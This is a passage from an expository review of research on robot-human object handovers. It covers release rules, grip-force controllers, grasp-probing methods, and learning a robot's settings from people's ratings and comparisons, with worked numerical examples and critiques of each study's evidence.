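An experiment at Disney with people as givers shows the effect of practice more clearly. In *Exploration of Geometry and Forces Occurring within Human-to-Robot Handovers* (Pan, Croft and Niemeyer, 2018), 22 people each handed a 250-gram baton to a robot 24 times. The robot caught the baton with an electromagnet and pulled it away at 10 or 20 centimetres per second. The pull peaked at 5.48 newtons on average, more than twice the baton's weight. In an earlier study of human pairs, receivers pulled with a force only about 2% greater than the object's weight.

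The peak pull fell steadily over the session. The order of the conditions varied between people, so it doesn't explain the drop. Pan, Croft and Niemeyer suggest that people came to trust the robot and let go sooner, or that they learned to predict its movement and relaxed their arm in time. Either way, people didn't have full control over the force. At the lower speed, it peaked 147 milliseconds after the robot began to pull, about as long as people need to react to a touch. At the higher speed it peaked sooner, so the robot could yank the baton away before the person could respond.

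Pan, Croft and Niemeyer (2018) analysed the ratings from the same experiment in *Evaluating Social Perception of Human-to-Robot Handovers Using the Robot Social Attributes Scale*. They found that people also rated the robot as warmer and less discomforting as the session went on. Ratings of competence showed no such trend but depended on how the robot took the baton, with a quick magnetic snatch scoring a full point higher than a slower, more careful contact. Asking people for their opinions therefore does not reliably avoid the effects of practice. A robot that tried several settings in turn and kept the one rated warmest would tend to favour the last one it tried.

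A robot's timing can change what people pay attention to. In *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication* (Admoni, Dragan and colleagues, 2014), HERB, the robot from Cakmak's experiment, handed coloured blocks to 32 people, who sorted them into a blue and a yellow box. HERB turned its head towards one of the boxes during each handover. For half of the participants, it sometimes held on to the block for an extra second, until its head had turned. The last block was 70% one colour, and HERB looked at the box for the other colour. With the delay, 63% of people followed its gaze, compared with 19% without it.

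HERB first delayed its release when handing over the third block. It released the fourth without a delay, but people who had experienced the delay were still more likely to look at its head at the right moment. They had learned to do this one block earlier, but someone who saw only the fourth handover might think they naturally watch a robot's face. *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (Keenan and Dessing, 2025) also reports, from virtual reality, that a robot's movement influences how people perform their side of a handover.

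### Telling a preference from a habit

Suppose someone prefers to take objects with a pull of 1 newton, but the robot only lets go at 3. The person learns to pull harder, and every pull that frees the object is at least 3 newtons. If the robot then sets its threshold to match this person's usual pull, the threshold will stay where it was, because the person adapted that pull to the robot's setting.

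Khanna and colleagues recommend that robots adapt their release to each person during the interaction. This could work well in practice, since two partners with a smooth routine do not need to know which of them started it. But a routine they never tried might be better, and the robot's data would not show this.

Experimenters already have ways to partly control for practice. Moon and colleagues used only first reaches, which keeps practice out of the results but shows only how newcomers behave. Leusmann and colleagues varied the order of the timings between people, so practice should not favour any one timing on average. Each person's ratings may still reflect the order they got, which is a problem for a robot that has to learn what that person wants.

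A stronger design would give people different habits on purpose. The experimenter would randomly assign them to practise with a robot that reaches early or one that reaches late, until their behaviour stops changing. Everyone would then try the full range of timings and set the robot to the one they like. If both groups choose the same timing, it is a preference. If each group chooses the timing it practised with, it is a habit. A simple model can separate the two when the result is somewhere in between:

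chosen time = (1 − *h*) × preferred time + *h* × practised time

Here *h* is the influence of habit, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose one group practises with a robot that reaches after 2.5 seconds and the other with one that reaches after 4.5, and they then choose 3.0 and 4.0 seconds on average. The practised times differ by 2 seconds and the chosen times by 1, so *h* is 0.5. The formula then gives a preferred time of 3.5 seconds for both groups. An experimenter who tested only one group and took its average choice as the preferred time would be wrong by half a second.

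The model assumes that the groups have the same average preference and that habit affects both equally. The groups could then swap robots, practise again and make a second choice, which would give a rough estimate of *h* for each person. Another session a few days later would show whether the habit fades.

People who get used to a fast robot may also come to prefer it, just as the Disney participants found their robot warmer after two dozen handovers. If someone will take parts from a robot every day, their opinion after practice is probably a better guide than their first impression, as long as they have also practised with the alternatives.

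## Deciding when to let go from the forces on the object

Once the receiver touches the object, the robot can decide when to open its gripper by measuring the forces on the object at its wrist or fingertips. Its release can be modeled on recordings of human givers. But a firm grasp and an accidental bump can produce the same force. Also, a receiver who likes a quick release may give high ratings to a robot that often drops things.

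### Grip that follows the load

Chan, Parker and colleagues (2012), in *Grip forces and load forces in handovers*, had 18 people pass weighted objects to each other in pairs while sensors recorded their grip and load forces. Giver and receiver used similar strategies. Ortenzi and colleagues describe the relation between grip force and load force as linear, except when either person carries very little of the load. The giver's grip therefore weakens roughly in proportion as the receiver takes the weight.

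A robot can do the same. Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, write the controller that Chan's group built on this finding as

grip force = *k* × load force + margin

Here *k* is the slope of the line, and the margin is a small extra force that does not depend on the load. Suppose a mug of tea weighs 4 newtons (about 400 grams), the slope is 1.5 and the margin is 2 newtons. The robot squeezes with 8 newtons while it carries the whole mug, with 5 when the receiver has taken half the weight, and with 2 when the receiver carries all of it. Human givers also keep some grip at that point. The robot needs another condition to open its fingers completely, which in Chan's controller was a slight upward pull.

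The right slope depends on the object's mass, shape and material. If the friction coefficient between fingers and mug is 0.5, two fingers squeezing with 8 newtons can hold up 8 newtons, twice the mug's weight. If the mug is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.2, they can hold up only 3.2 newtons, and the mug slips before the receiver has touched it. A steeper slope would prevent this but would make a dry mug harder to pull free. Kupcsik and colleagues made the slope one of seven settings that their robot tuned from people's feedback.

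In *A human-inspired controller for robot-human object handovers*, Chan (2012) implemented the controller on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, and compared several tunings in a user study. Chan reports that it made handovers more efficient and more intuitive than existing controllers.

*A Human-Inspired Controller for Fluid Human-Robot Handovers* again found a nearly linear relation, in 25 handovers among three people. The givers also lowered their hands during the transfer while the receivers raised theirs, so people transfer the load partly by moving their arms. The researchers gave a robot both behaviours and compared it with a version that kept its full grip until it carried less than 20% of the weight, then opened its hand. The first version produced smaller unnecessary forces and shorter transfers, but each version was tested in four handovers, all with the same person and water bottle.

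A robot that waits for the load to change will probably still let go later than a person would. Khanna, Björkman and Smith (2023), in *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications*, recorded people passing a baton and found that in all 13 pairs, the taker's grip became stronger than the giver's before the load shifted to the taker. They suggest that robots use the load shift as a fallback. If nothing else has triggered the release by then, they argue, the robot can safely assume that the taker has a sufficient grip and begin to loosen its own.

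This assumption holds for the people in the recordings, who were all trying to take the baton. It implies that someone taking an object will have gripped it by the time the load shifts. The robot has to infer the reverse, that a shift in load means someone has gripped the object, and this can fail when someone nudges the object from below without meaning to take it.

### A light pull and an early release

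Receivers seem to like robots that let go early. Han and Yanco studied proactive release in *The Effects of Proactive Release Behaviors During Human-Robot Handovers* (2019). According to Ortenzi and colleagues, it made handovers more fluent and improved people's opinion of them, compared with a fixed release strategy. Similarly, hardly anyone in Controzzi's experiment found even the fastest release too early.

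In *Optimal Interaction Forces for Natural Robot-Human Handover*, from the mid-2010s, Hendrich, Liebrecht and colleagues varied the force a person had to apply before the gripper opened, from 0.5 to 20 newtons. People scored each setting from 0 to 15. Everyone disliked thresholds above 10 newtons, and thresholds of 1 newton or lower scored best, whether the arm was stiff or gave way slightly. A further analysis suggested that people accept a higher threshold for a heavier object. Consistent with this, takers in Khanna's pairs pulled harder on the heavier baton, but the pull rose by a smaller factor than the weight. A threshold that grows in strict proportion to weight may therefore require more force than people are used to applying.

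Hendrich and colleagues warn that a low threshold makes it easier to trigger the gripper by accident, but their participants' scores hardly reflected this risk. People scored vertical and horizontal gripper orientations about the same, even though a drop was more likely with the gripper vertical. The researchers do not report how often objects fell or how many people took part, so the scores show that people dislike struggling to take an object from a robot, but not how many drops they would accept to avoid it.

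### Copying the moment when people let go

A robot can learn from recordings when human givers start to release, instead of using a threshold set by hand. Khanna and colleagues trained a neural network on their baton recordings that takes in 833 milliseconds of force and torque readings. They labeled the last 250 milliseconds before the taker's grip became stronger than the giver's as the start of a release, and earlier moments as too soon.

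In a 2022 experiment, Baxter, a research robot, handed objects to 20 people using this network and two simpler rules, one based on the load and one on the pull. The network detected handovers faster than the rules did with the object used to train it, though the gain might be smaller with unfamiliar objects. Nineteen of the 20 participants ranked the network as the most natural, which is strong evidence that receivers preferred it to the two rules.

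The training labels are fairly crude. They place the start of release at 250 milliseconds for every pair, although some pairs were much quicker than others. The "too soon" examples came from real handovers, mostly from before the taker had touched the baton, so a network could tell most of them from the release examples by detecting any contact at all. The training data included no accidental touches, and the experiment with Baxter compared versions only on people who were there to take the object.

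A second network predicts how a giver's grip changes after the release begins. Khanna, Björkman and Smith (2023), in *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers*, trained it on 1,235 handovers from 11 pairs of people and tested it on 253 from two other pairs. Given the forces so far, it predicts the giver's grip force over the next 583 milliseconds. In typical test cases, the predicted force stayed close to the real one and reached zero at the same time. Testing on new pairs is fairer than testing on more handovers from the same people, but two pairs are few, and the researchers had not yet tried the network on a robot. A robot that planned its whole release this way would also need a way to stop if the receiver's hand slipped halfway through.

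The robot could also adapt to the object's weight. In the human recordings, a heavier baton significantly lengthened the giver's release in 12 of the 13 pairs. Khanna, Björkman and Smith have since used such findings to develop an adaptive release strategy for robots (*Impact of Object Weight in Handovers*, 2025).

### When a touch looks like a grasp

A common rule has the robot let go when the receiver lifts the object. Li, Shao and Hsu (2026), in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, tested a version with this condition:

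release if upward force ≥ the larger of 0.8 × weight and 0.5 newtons

The fixed 0.5 newtons applies to objects that weigh less than 0.625 newtons (about 64 grams), for which 80% of the weight would be hard to distinguish from sensor noise.

Suppose the robot holds out a full bottle that weighs 10 newtons. The receiver grasps it securely and lifts with 6 newtons, expecting the robot to let go. The rule requires 8, so the robot keeps holding, and the receiver has to work out that they need to lift harder. Now suppose the robot holds out a toothbrush that weighs 0.4 newtons, and the receiver's knuckle bumps it from below with 0.5 newtons. The robot lets go and the toothbrush falls.

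Raising the threshold would keep the robot from releasing the toothbrush too soon but make the bottle even harder to take. Separate thresholds for light and heavy objects would only partly solve this, because a hand under a bottle can push up with 8 newtons without gripping it. No threshold on upward force can distinguish that push from a grasp that lifts equally hard.

Khanna and colleagues' user study, in which people and a robot filled a shelf together, shows a related problem with pulls. The robot measured force only along the direction of the handover, so a person could support much of the object's weight from underneath without the robot detecting that they were taking it.

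Researchers have tried to recognise accidental contact from richer data. Ortenzi and colleagues describe a robot hand that tightened its grip when touch sensors in its fingers detected a disturbance, and a learning method that distinguished pulls, pushes, bumps and holds. Such methods still have to interpret whatever forces the receiver applies. A push may be an attempt to correct the arm's path, a possibility that none of these release rules accounts for.

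### Moving the object to test the grasp

In Li and colleagues' method, the robot moves the object a little and measures how the receiver's hand responds. For example, a finger that is only touching a mug from below resists when the robot moves the mug down but not when the robot moves it up. A hand that has closed around the mug resists both movements.

The robot weighs the object before the handover. When it detects at least 0.5 newtons of force from the hand, it begins to make small vertical movements. It records how fast it is trying to move and how hard the hand pushes back, 200 times a second, and keeps the last second of data. It then fits a model with two slopes:

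upward force from the hand = (slope for moving down) × (intended downward speed)

downward force from the hand = (slope for moving up) × (intended upward speed)

The model uses the intended speed because a firm hand may stop the object from moving. Two slopes are necessary because a hand can push against an object from one side without being able to pull it back. A single slope would imply equal resistance in both directions.

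The robot lets go if the model predicts that, within the robot's range of speeds, the hand could produce a downward force of 0.5 newtons and an upward force of 0.5 newtons or half the object's weight, whichever is greater. For a 4-newton mug, the hand must therefore be able to produce 2 newtons upward and 0.5 downward. In a hypothetical example, the robot's top speed is 0.1 metres per second, and the slopes for a firm grasp are 30 newtons per metre per second when the robot moves down and 20 when it moves up. Multiplying each slope by the top speed gives 3 newtons upward and 2 downward, so the robot lets go.

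| Contact with the mug | Upward force available | Downward force available | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm grasp | 3 N | 2 N | Release |
| Finger underneath | 3 N | 0 N | Hold |
| Hand resting on top | 0 N | 2 N | Hold |
| Loose grasp | 1 N | 0.7 N | Hold |

The slopes are estimates, so the robot also calculates how uncertain they are and lets go only if the three forces are possible at a confidence level of 99%. If it has moved only downwards so far, it has no evidence about the other slope and cannot pass the test, however hard the hand pushes up. To fill such gaps, it compares 11 target positions up to 2 centimetres above or below the gripper ten times a second, predicts how much each would reduce its uncertainty, and picks the best after applying a small penalty for longer movements.

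With this method, the person holding the 10-newton bottle only has to resist with 5 newtons when the robot lowers it, instead of lifting with 8. The knuckle under the toothbrush exerts no downward force, so the robot keeps hold of the toothbrush.

The test considers only vertical forces, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a strong sideways push can make it give the wrong result, because friction then resists movement both up and down. The test would probably make the opposite error when someone offers an open palm for the robot to put a plate on, since a palm can't pull the plate down. The half-weight condition also assumes that a hand able to supply 5 newtons during the test will supply 10 once the robot lets go, which may not be true of someone with a weak arm.

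### Twelve blindfolded receivers

Li and colleagues compared the method with the lifting rule and a cruder rule that opened the gripper whenever the force from the hand exceeded 1 newton in any direction. Twelve people each took 10 of 30 rigid objects with each method, giving 120 handovers per method. The researchers blindfolded the participants so that they could not compensate for the robot's mistakes by watching it. The blindfolds also simulated handovers to a blind person or to a mechanic reaching out from under a car.

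Three experts watched videos of the handovers and judged whether the person had a firm grasp when the gripper opened. They were not told which method the robot was using, although its probing movements may have let them guess. Their judgments agreed well. The active method succeeded in 97.5% of handovers (3 failures out of 120), the crude rule in 67.5% (39 failures) and the lifting rule in 65.0% (42 failures). A failure was not always a drop, because the person might have caught the object or the robot might never have let go.

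The crude rule mostly failed by releasing too soon. The lifting rule made both of the errors in the examples above. One participant complained that the robot dropped a toothbrush and a pill box before the participant had hold of them. Another said they could not get bulky, heavy objects away from the robot "even after several attempts".

The gap is too large to be chance, but the conditions favoured the active method. The experimenters told participants to grasp the object and then avoid moving quickly or forcefully, which discourages the lift that the other method waits for. Participants were also blindfolded. This was a sensible way to isolate the robot's decision, but people who can see might notice that the robot is still holding on and pull harder. The success rates therefore probably exaggerate the difference for sighted receivers who know they need to lift the object.

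The lifting rule was also a simplified stand-in for controllers like Chan's, because the gripper could not adjust its force during the handover. With the slope and margin from the mug example, a proportional controller would have loosened its grip on the 10-newton bottle from 17 newtons to 8 by the time the receiver was lifting with 6. The receiver might then have been able to pull the bottle free. Li and colleagues cite *A Human-Inspired Controller for Fluid Human-Robot Handovers* as evidence that the simplification does not reduce success. But that experiment compared forces and durations over eight handovers with one person, which is too few to compare success rates, so the advantage over a full proportional controller is still unknown.

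### Good ratings for a robot that lets go too soon

After 10 handovers with each method, participants filled in one standard questionnaire on workload and one on usability, each scored from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Active method | Any force above 1 N | Lifting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 97.5% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Workload (lower is better) | 34.6 | 28.9 | 39.3 |
| Usability (higher is better) | 63.5 | 67.9 | 56.5 |

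The crude rule had the best score on both questionnaires, even though it failed 13 times as often as the active method. Li and colleagues describe workload and usability as comparable across the three methods. With 12 participants, the differences between the first two methods may be due to chance, and the researchers report neither a statistical test nor the spread of the scores. But even equal ratings would be surprising, because one of the two methods let go when the person did not have a firm grasp in about one of every three handovers.

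The most likely explanation is that the crude rule required very little of people. When they touched the object, they either got it or it fell, and they did not have to wait in either case. One participant said that the active robot sometimes took too long to check. Drops also mattered little to participants, since the objects were not theirs and nobody needed them. Neither questionnaire has a question about whether the robot let go safely. The workload questionnaire does have one about how successful the person was, but someone who drops a bottle while blindfolded may blame themselves.

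Suppose a robot could choose among the three methods and used the usability score as its reward function. It would pick the crude rule and learn to open its gripper at the first touch. The engineer could add a penalty for failures:

reward = usability score − *c* × share of handovers that fail

If *c* is 10, the crude rule still scores higher than the active method, by 64.7 to 63.3. If *c* is 20, the active method scores higher, by 63.0 to 61.4. The two score equally when *c* is about 15. We can't get *c* from the ratings, because it depends on what the robot is handing over. A dropped sponge hardly matters, but a dropped mug of hot tea could injure someone. A robot that learned its reward from handing over sponges would let go of the mug just as readily.

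Asking for a rating after every handover might reveal more. If people gave the crude rule 90 points for each success and 22 for each failure, its average over these handovers would be 67.9, the same as its actual usability score. The average would not show that people strongly disliked the failures and liked the quick successes just as strongly. A robot that had the separate ratings could learn that people want a quick release once they have hold of the object, and look for a faster way to check their grasp. The experiment doesn't show whether people felt this way, since each person gave only one score per method.

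### Waiting for a sustained pull

In another experiment, ratings mostly matched reliability. Marra, Berti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover*, had a humanoid robot hold out a box in both hands, with force sensors in its fingertips. To train the robot, an operator controlled it remotely while eight people took the box. Before taking it, people often tapped it, pulled it the wrong way or tugged at it briefly. They said aloud when they began pulling to take the box, and the operator opened the robot's hands about a second later.

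The design is useful because the receivers themselves marked when they wanted the box. It also supplied the misleading contacts that Khanna's recordings lacked. The robot learned from the receivers which pulls were genuine, but it learned how long to wait from the operator, because the researchers chose the one-second delay.

The robot uses about 0.9 seconds of touch history, which a separate network condenses from 1,536 force values to 24. The researchers first compared this with using only the current forces, on 10 recordings full of shakes, taps and pushes. The robot's planned hand movement crossed the threshold for opening 51 times with the current forces alone and three times with the history. The researchers do not say how many genuine pulls each version recognised, and a robot that hardly ever opened its hands would also have a low count.

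The main experiment addresses that objection. Ten new people each did 10 trials with three versions of the robot. In half the trials, the robot was supposed to let go. In the other half, it had to keep hold for 30 seconds while the person tapped the box, pushed it the wrong way, tugged at it briefly or just held it. One version had both touch history and compliant arms, which yielded to the person's pull. The other two each lacked one of these features.

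| Measure | Both features | Compliance only | Touch history only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct release or hold | 93% | 54% | 82% |
| Median delay after the pull began | 1.70 s | 2.35 s | 2.00 s |
| Peak pull | 4.07 N | 4.67 N | 4.74 N |
| Smoothness (1 to 7) | 6.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 6.2 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| People who ranked it first | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Without touch history, the robot let go in nine out of ten trials in which the person was only holding the box. The researchers think it mistook the yielding of its own arms for a sign that the person was taking the box. In trials without compliance, people sometimes pulled the box out of the robot's hands before the hands had opened, and the box fell in 4% of trials. In one trial with the full version, the robot held on through two brief tugs that reached 3.8 newtons, then released the box after an equally strong pull lasting about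 1.5 seconds. A simple force threshold could not have distinguished the tugs from the pull. Brief, hard tugs were still the full version's main weakness, and it handled only 60% of those trials correctly.

People preferred the most reliable robot here, which seems to contradict Li's result. But the full version also responded fastest and needed the weakest pull, so people did not have to give up speed or ease to get reliability. Participants had also spent half their trials trying to make the robot let go when it shouldn't, and the questionnaire asked them directly whether it had released unexpectedly, so they had much more reason to notice unsafe releases than someone who simply wants a bottle.

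One participant ranked the version without touch history first because they valued its smoothness more than the full version's reliability. Yet all 10 participants, including this one, rated the full version as the safest. A robot that asked this person only for an overall ranking would learn to ignore touch and let go of a box that someone is only steadying. It would have to ask about safety separately to learn that this person considered the full version safer.

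The two experiments also treat a firm grasp differently. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the robot should release the object once the receiver has closed a hand around it. Marra and colleagues count it as a mistake if the robot lets go while the receiver is holding the box without pulling. Each robot would therefore fail part of the other's test, because Li's robot checks whether the person could hold the object, and Marra's checks whether the person is trying to take it now. Someone steadying a heavy box while they find their footing might be able to hold it but not want to take it yet. A person may also want an object they can't hold, as when they tug at a slippery glass with two fingers.

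A robot could require both, probing the grasp as soon as the person takes hold and then letting go at the first deliberate pull. That might also shorten the wait, because the robot would no longer need a second of pulling to rule out an accident. If the person held on firmly without pulling, as some of Khanna's participants did, the robot could ask whether they were ready.

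## Learning stiffness, timing and release from ratings and comparisons

The best release rule depends on how the arm moves. When the arm is soft rather than stiff, a receiver has to lift a bottle further before the robot measures the same force, so an engineer who softens the arm may also have to loosen the grip. Tuning the settings one at a time can therefore miss good combinations. In 2016, Kupcsik and colleagues had a robot tune seven settings together, using only people's opinions of each handover.

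### Seven settings for a moving receiver

The researchers had in mind handovers to people on the move, such as giving water to marathon runners. In their experiment, a robot arm with a three-fingered hand held out a 1.5-litre bottle. The receiver walked up, took it, judged the handover and walked away. A depth camera measured the speed of the receiver's hand while they were still more than a metre from the robot, and the robot then chose seven values:

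- the distance at which it starts to follow the hand
- the distance at which it stops relying on the camera and predicts the hand's path instead
- the arm's stiffness up and down, towards and away from the receiver, and sideways (three settings)
- the arm's stiffness against being turned
- the slope of the grip rule, which determines how much of the bottle's weight the receiver must carry before the fingers begin to open

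The robot drew each value at random from around an average, so that it tried something slightly different every time:

setting = base value + (change per metre per second × hand speed) + random variation

At first, the engineers chose the base values, and hand speed did not affect the settings. The robot had to learn better base values, how each setting should change with hand speed, and how much random variation to keep.

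### One reward model for two kinds of answer

After a handover, the receiver could rate it from 1 to 10 or say whether it was better than another one. People mostly gave ratings when a handover was very good or very bad.

People's ratings can be inconsistent. In a user study with eight people, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that participants often gave different ratings to robot behaviour that scored about the same on the task's own measure. Even so, robots trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than robots trained on simulated, consistent ones. Bıyık (2020) used only comparisons in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, because people find it hard to put a number on a robot's behaviour. But if every handover became two points better, people's comparisons would stay the same, so a robot trained only on comparisons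 could not learn whether its best handover was excellent or merely the least bad.

Kupcsik's robot combined ratings and comparisons using a Gaussian process, a method that estimates an unknown function from a few noisy measurements by assuming that similar inputs have similar outputs. For each input, it gives a best estimate and its uncertainty. Here the input is a combination of settings and hand speed, and the output is the reward.

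In a hypothetical example, the robot adjusts only its stiffness. Its initial estimate of the reward is 5 at every stiffness, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 2 points. A person then gives a handover at 300 newtons per metre a rating of 8, and ratings typically vary by about 1 point.

| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Estimated reward | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| 400 | 6.5 | 1.7 |
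| 600 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The estimate at a stiffness of 300 is below 8 because the rating may have been generous. The rating also raises the estimate at 400, a similar stiffness, but barely changes it at 600. The robot also makes an assumption about how quickly this influence fades, which it adjusts to fit the data.

Unlike a weighted sum, a Gaussian process can represent a reward that rises and then falls as stiffness increases. If the reward were a weight times the stiffness, the best arm would always be either the softest or the stiffest available, and the robot could never learn that someone likes a medium setting. Benavoli (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, lists this flexibility and the estimates of uncertainty among the reasons to use the method.

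For comparisons, Kupcsik and colleagues used a formula from Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*:

probability of preferring handover A to handover B = Φ((reward of A − reward of B) ÷ (√2 × noise))

Here Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a number, so it turns a difference of 0 into 50% and a large positive difference into nearly 100%. The noise is the typical error in a person's impression of one handover. The √2 appears because a comparison involves two impressions, each with its own error.

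Suppose the estimated rewards are 8 and 6.8 and the noise is 1. Dividing the difference of 1.2 by √2 gives about 0.85, and Φ(0.85) is about 80%, so the person is expected to choose the handover with the higher estimate about four times out of five. With noise of 2 the probability falls to 66%, and with noise of 0.5 it rises to 96%. If the person chooses the handover with the lower estimate, the robot moves the two estimates closer together, and it makes a larger adjustment when it assumes less noise in people's choices.

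The robot then looks for the rewards that best fit all the ratings and comparisons while staying similar for similar settings. It also estimates the noise in each kind of answer from the data, so it can rely less on ratings if they are erratic. Kupcsik and colleagues do not report how many answers of each kind people gave, or whether the robot would have learned as well from one kind alone. Later software also combines different kinds of feedback. *POLAR* (2022), for example, fits one Gaussian process to comparisons, graded labels and people's suggestions for improvement.

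### Updating in limited steps

With a reward model, the robot can score handovers it has never carried out. Before each update, it generates a large number of imaginary combinations of settings and hand speed, looks up their estimated rewards, and makes the better ones more likely:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^((estimated reward − baseline) ÷ *η*)

The baseline depends on hand speed because fast receivers are harder to hand objects to. Otherwise, the robot might avoid settings only because it had tried them on fast receivers. Lowering *η* makes the robot favour high rewards more strongly, concentrating the probability on a few top-scoring settings. A large *η* leaves the probabilities almost unchanged.

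The robot chooses *η* so that the new probabilities do not differ too much from the old ones. Kupcsik and colleagues measured this difference with relative entropy, which is 0 if nothing has changed, and limited it to 0.75 per update. If the robot had been choosing evenly among 100 combinations, this limit would let it discard about half of them in one update, but not all except the best. The limit is useful because the reward model is least reliable where people have given the fewest answers. Without it, a few generous ratings could lead the robot to choose a stiffness that nobody had tried.

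Each learning run began with 40 handovers to give the reward model a reasonable start. The robot then updated its settings after every ten further handovers. The researchers repeated the process five times from the beginning. On average, the estimated reward rose from 6.8 to about 8.

### A softer arm and a firmer grip

The table shows the engineers' starting values and the average values the robot learned. The researchers report some changes only roughly.

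| Setting | Start | Learned, slow receiver | Learned, hand moving at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness up and down (N/m) | 450 | 474 | 193 |
| Stiffness towards the receiver (N/m) | 275 | about 180 | about 235 |
| Stiffness sideways (N/m) | 275 | about 180 | about 170 |
| Stiffness against turning (Nm/rad) | 2.75 | 1.29 | 0.98 |
| Slope of the grip rule | 2.5 | 3.63 | 4.23 |
| Start following the hand (mm) | 600 | 541 | 550 |
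| Stop relying on the camera (mm) | 200 | 269 | 315 |

(The column for slow receivers gives the base values, which strictly apply to a hand at rest.)

For slow receivers, the arm became easier to turn and push sideways, which let the bottle line up quickly with the receiver's hand. The arm stayed stiff up and down. Kupcsik and colleagues found that this shortened the handover and helped avoid cases in which the robot did not let go. This is probably because the arm behaves like a spring. To put 12 newtons on it, a receiver has to lift the bottle 2.5 centimetres at the learned stiffness of 474 newtons per metre, but 6.2 centimetres at 193.

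For moving receivers, the robot learned a softer arm and a firmer grip. Nearly all of the softening was vertical. In the direction the receiver came from, the arm was stiffer than for slow receivers, though still softer than at the start. This is surprising because the researchers also report that preferred handovers had much lower forces in that direction. They did not vary one stiffness at a time, so their results do not show which changes lowered the forces.

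With the steeper grip slope, the fingers started to move only when the receiver carried about 80% of the bottle's weight, up from 50% at the start. The lifting rule that often failed in Li and colleagues' experiment also used 80%, but their receivers were blindfolded, while Kupcsik's could see the robot.

People still cared about speed. Good handovers to slow receivers lasted between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, about as long as handovers between two people, and disliked ones typically lasted 1 to 2 seconds. Moving receivers strongly preferred quicker handovers, even within 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. But their hands typically moved at no more than 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace. A marathon runner passes a water station several times faster, so the experiment provides little evidence about the water-station handovers that inspired it.

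### Progress measured by the learned reward

The rise from 6.8 to about 8 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score came from the reward model that the robot was learning to maximise. If the model overestimated how much people liked some settings, the robot would have moved towards those settings. New answers would correct some of these errors, since the researchers calculated each score from handovers that people had just judged, but the model still combined those answers with all the earlier ones.

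The starting score was also an average over random variations on the engineers' settings, some of which were presumably worse than the settings themselves. If the robot varied the settings less as it learned, the average would have risen even with the same base values. Practice may also have raised people's ratings, as it seems to have done for warmth in the Disney experiment with the baton.

A short test at the end would have resolved all of this. The robot could have alternated between the engineers' settings and the learned ones, with no random variation, and people could have said which they preferred without knowing which was which. If the model was right and the noise was 1, a gain of 1.2 points should have led them to choose the learned settings about 80% of the time.

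Kupcsik and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one object and few people. They repeated the learning five times and got fairly consistent results under the same conditions, but this does not show that the settings would suit a different bottle or a new receiver.

### Twenty comparisons for a walking receiver

In *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) took the robot's movement from recordings of people and used comparisons only to tune how the robot carried out that movement. They then had people vote on the learned settings.

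The researchers recorded 1,000 handovers in which one person handed an object to another who was walking. In 900 of these, the receiver went straight to the giver, and in the other 100 they wandered or paused. When someone approaches the robot, it compares their path so far with the recorded paths and picks the most similar ones. It then averages what the human givers did next, giving more weight to the closer matches. On recordings the researchers had set aside for testing, the predicted position of the giver's hand was off by about 55 millimetres for direct approaches and 62 for unusual ones. This error shows how well the robot imitates givers but doesn't measure how well it suits receivers.

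The robot then tuned four settings over 20 rounds of comparisons:

| Setting | Range allowed | Value learned |
|---|---|---|
| Stiffness | 80 to 140 | 114.3 |
| Damping (resistance to fast movement) | 10 to 20 | 17.1 |
| Look-ahead time | 0 to 1 second | 0.14 seconds |
| Release threshold | 5 to 20 newtons | 7.1 newtons |

The look-ahead time makes the robot aim for where its hand should be a moment later, which compensates for delays in the camera and the arm. All four settings affect one another. For example, a soft arm lags behind its target, so it may need a longer look-ahead time.

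Kim and colleagues used CoSpar, a method that Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* to find a comfortable walk for people wearing a motorised leg frame. CoSpar uses the same comparison formula as Kupcsik's robot but chooses what to try next differently. In each round, it draws one reward function at random from all those that fit the answers so far and tries the settings that score highest under it. At first these functions differ widely, so the robot tries a variety of settings. As answers accumulate, the functions become more alike and the trials concentrate on the settings people seem to like.

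Twenty rounds are not many for four settings. Tucker and colleagues used 20 trials per person to choose among 15 values of a single setting, and people could also suggest a longer or shorter step. Even ten values for each of Kim's four settings would give 10,000 combinations. The robot estimates the rewards of untried combinations by assuming that similar settings have similar rewards.

The allowed range may also have affected the learned release threshold. The threshold was 7.1 newtons, and Kim's robot could not go below 5, but people in the experiment by Hendrich and colleagues liked thresholds of 1 newton or less best. There may have been a good reason for the limit, since a moving arm produces forces of its own that could trigger an early release. Still, 7.1 newtons is only the best value the robot found within its range, and people might have preferred one outside it.

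### Twenty-nine answers out of forty

To test the tuning, Kim and colleagues had eight people try the robot with the learned settings and with unoptimised ones, five times each, and say each time which they found more satisfactory. People chose the learned settings in 29 of the 40 comparisons (72.5%). If they had no preference and all the answers were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur 0.6% of the time.

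However, as in Cakmak's experiment, each person gave five answers, so the answers are not independent. If each person's five answers carried as much information as single answers from two or three separate people, the probability would rise to about 4%. If they carried only as much as one answer, the result would be equivalent to about six people out of eight, and a split at least that uneven occurs by chance 29% of the time. The learned settings were probably better than the alternatives for this group, but the evidence is weaker than the 0.6% suggests.

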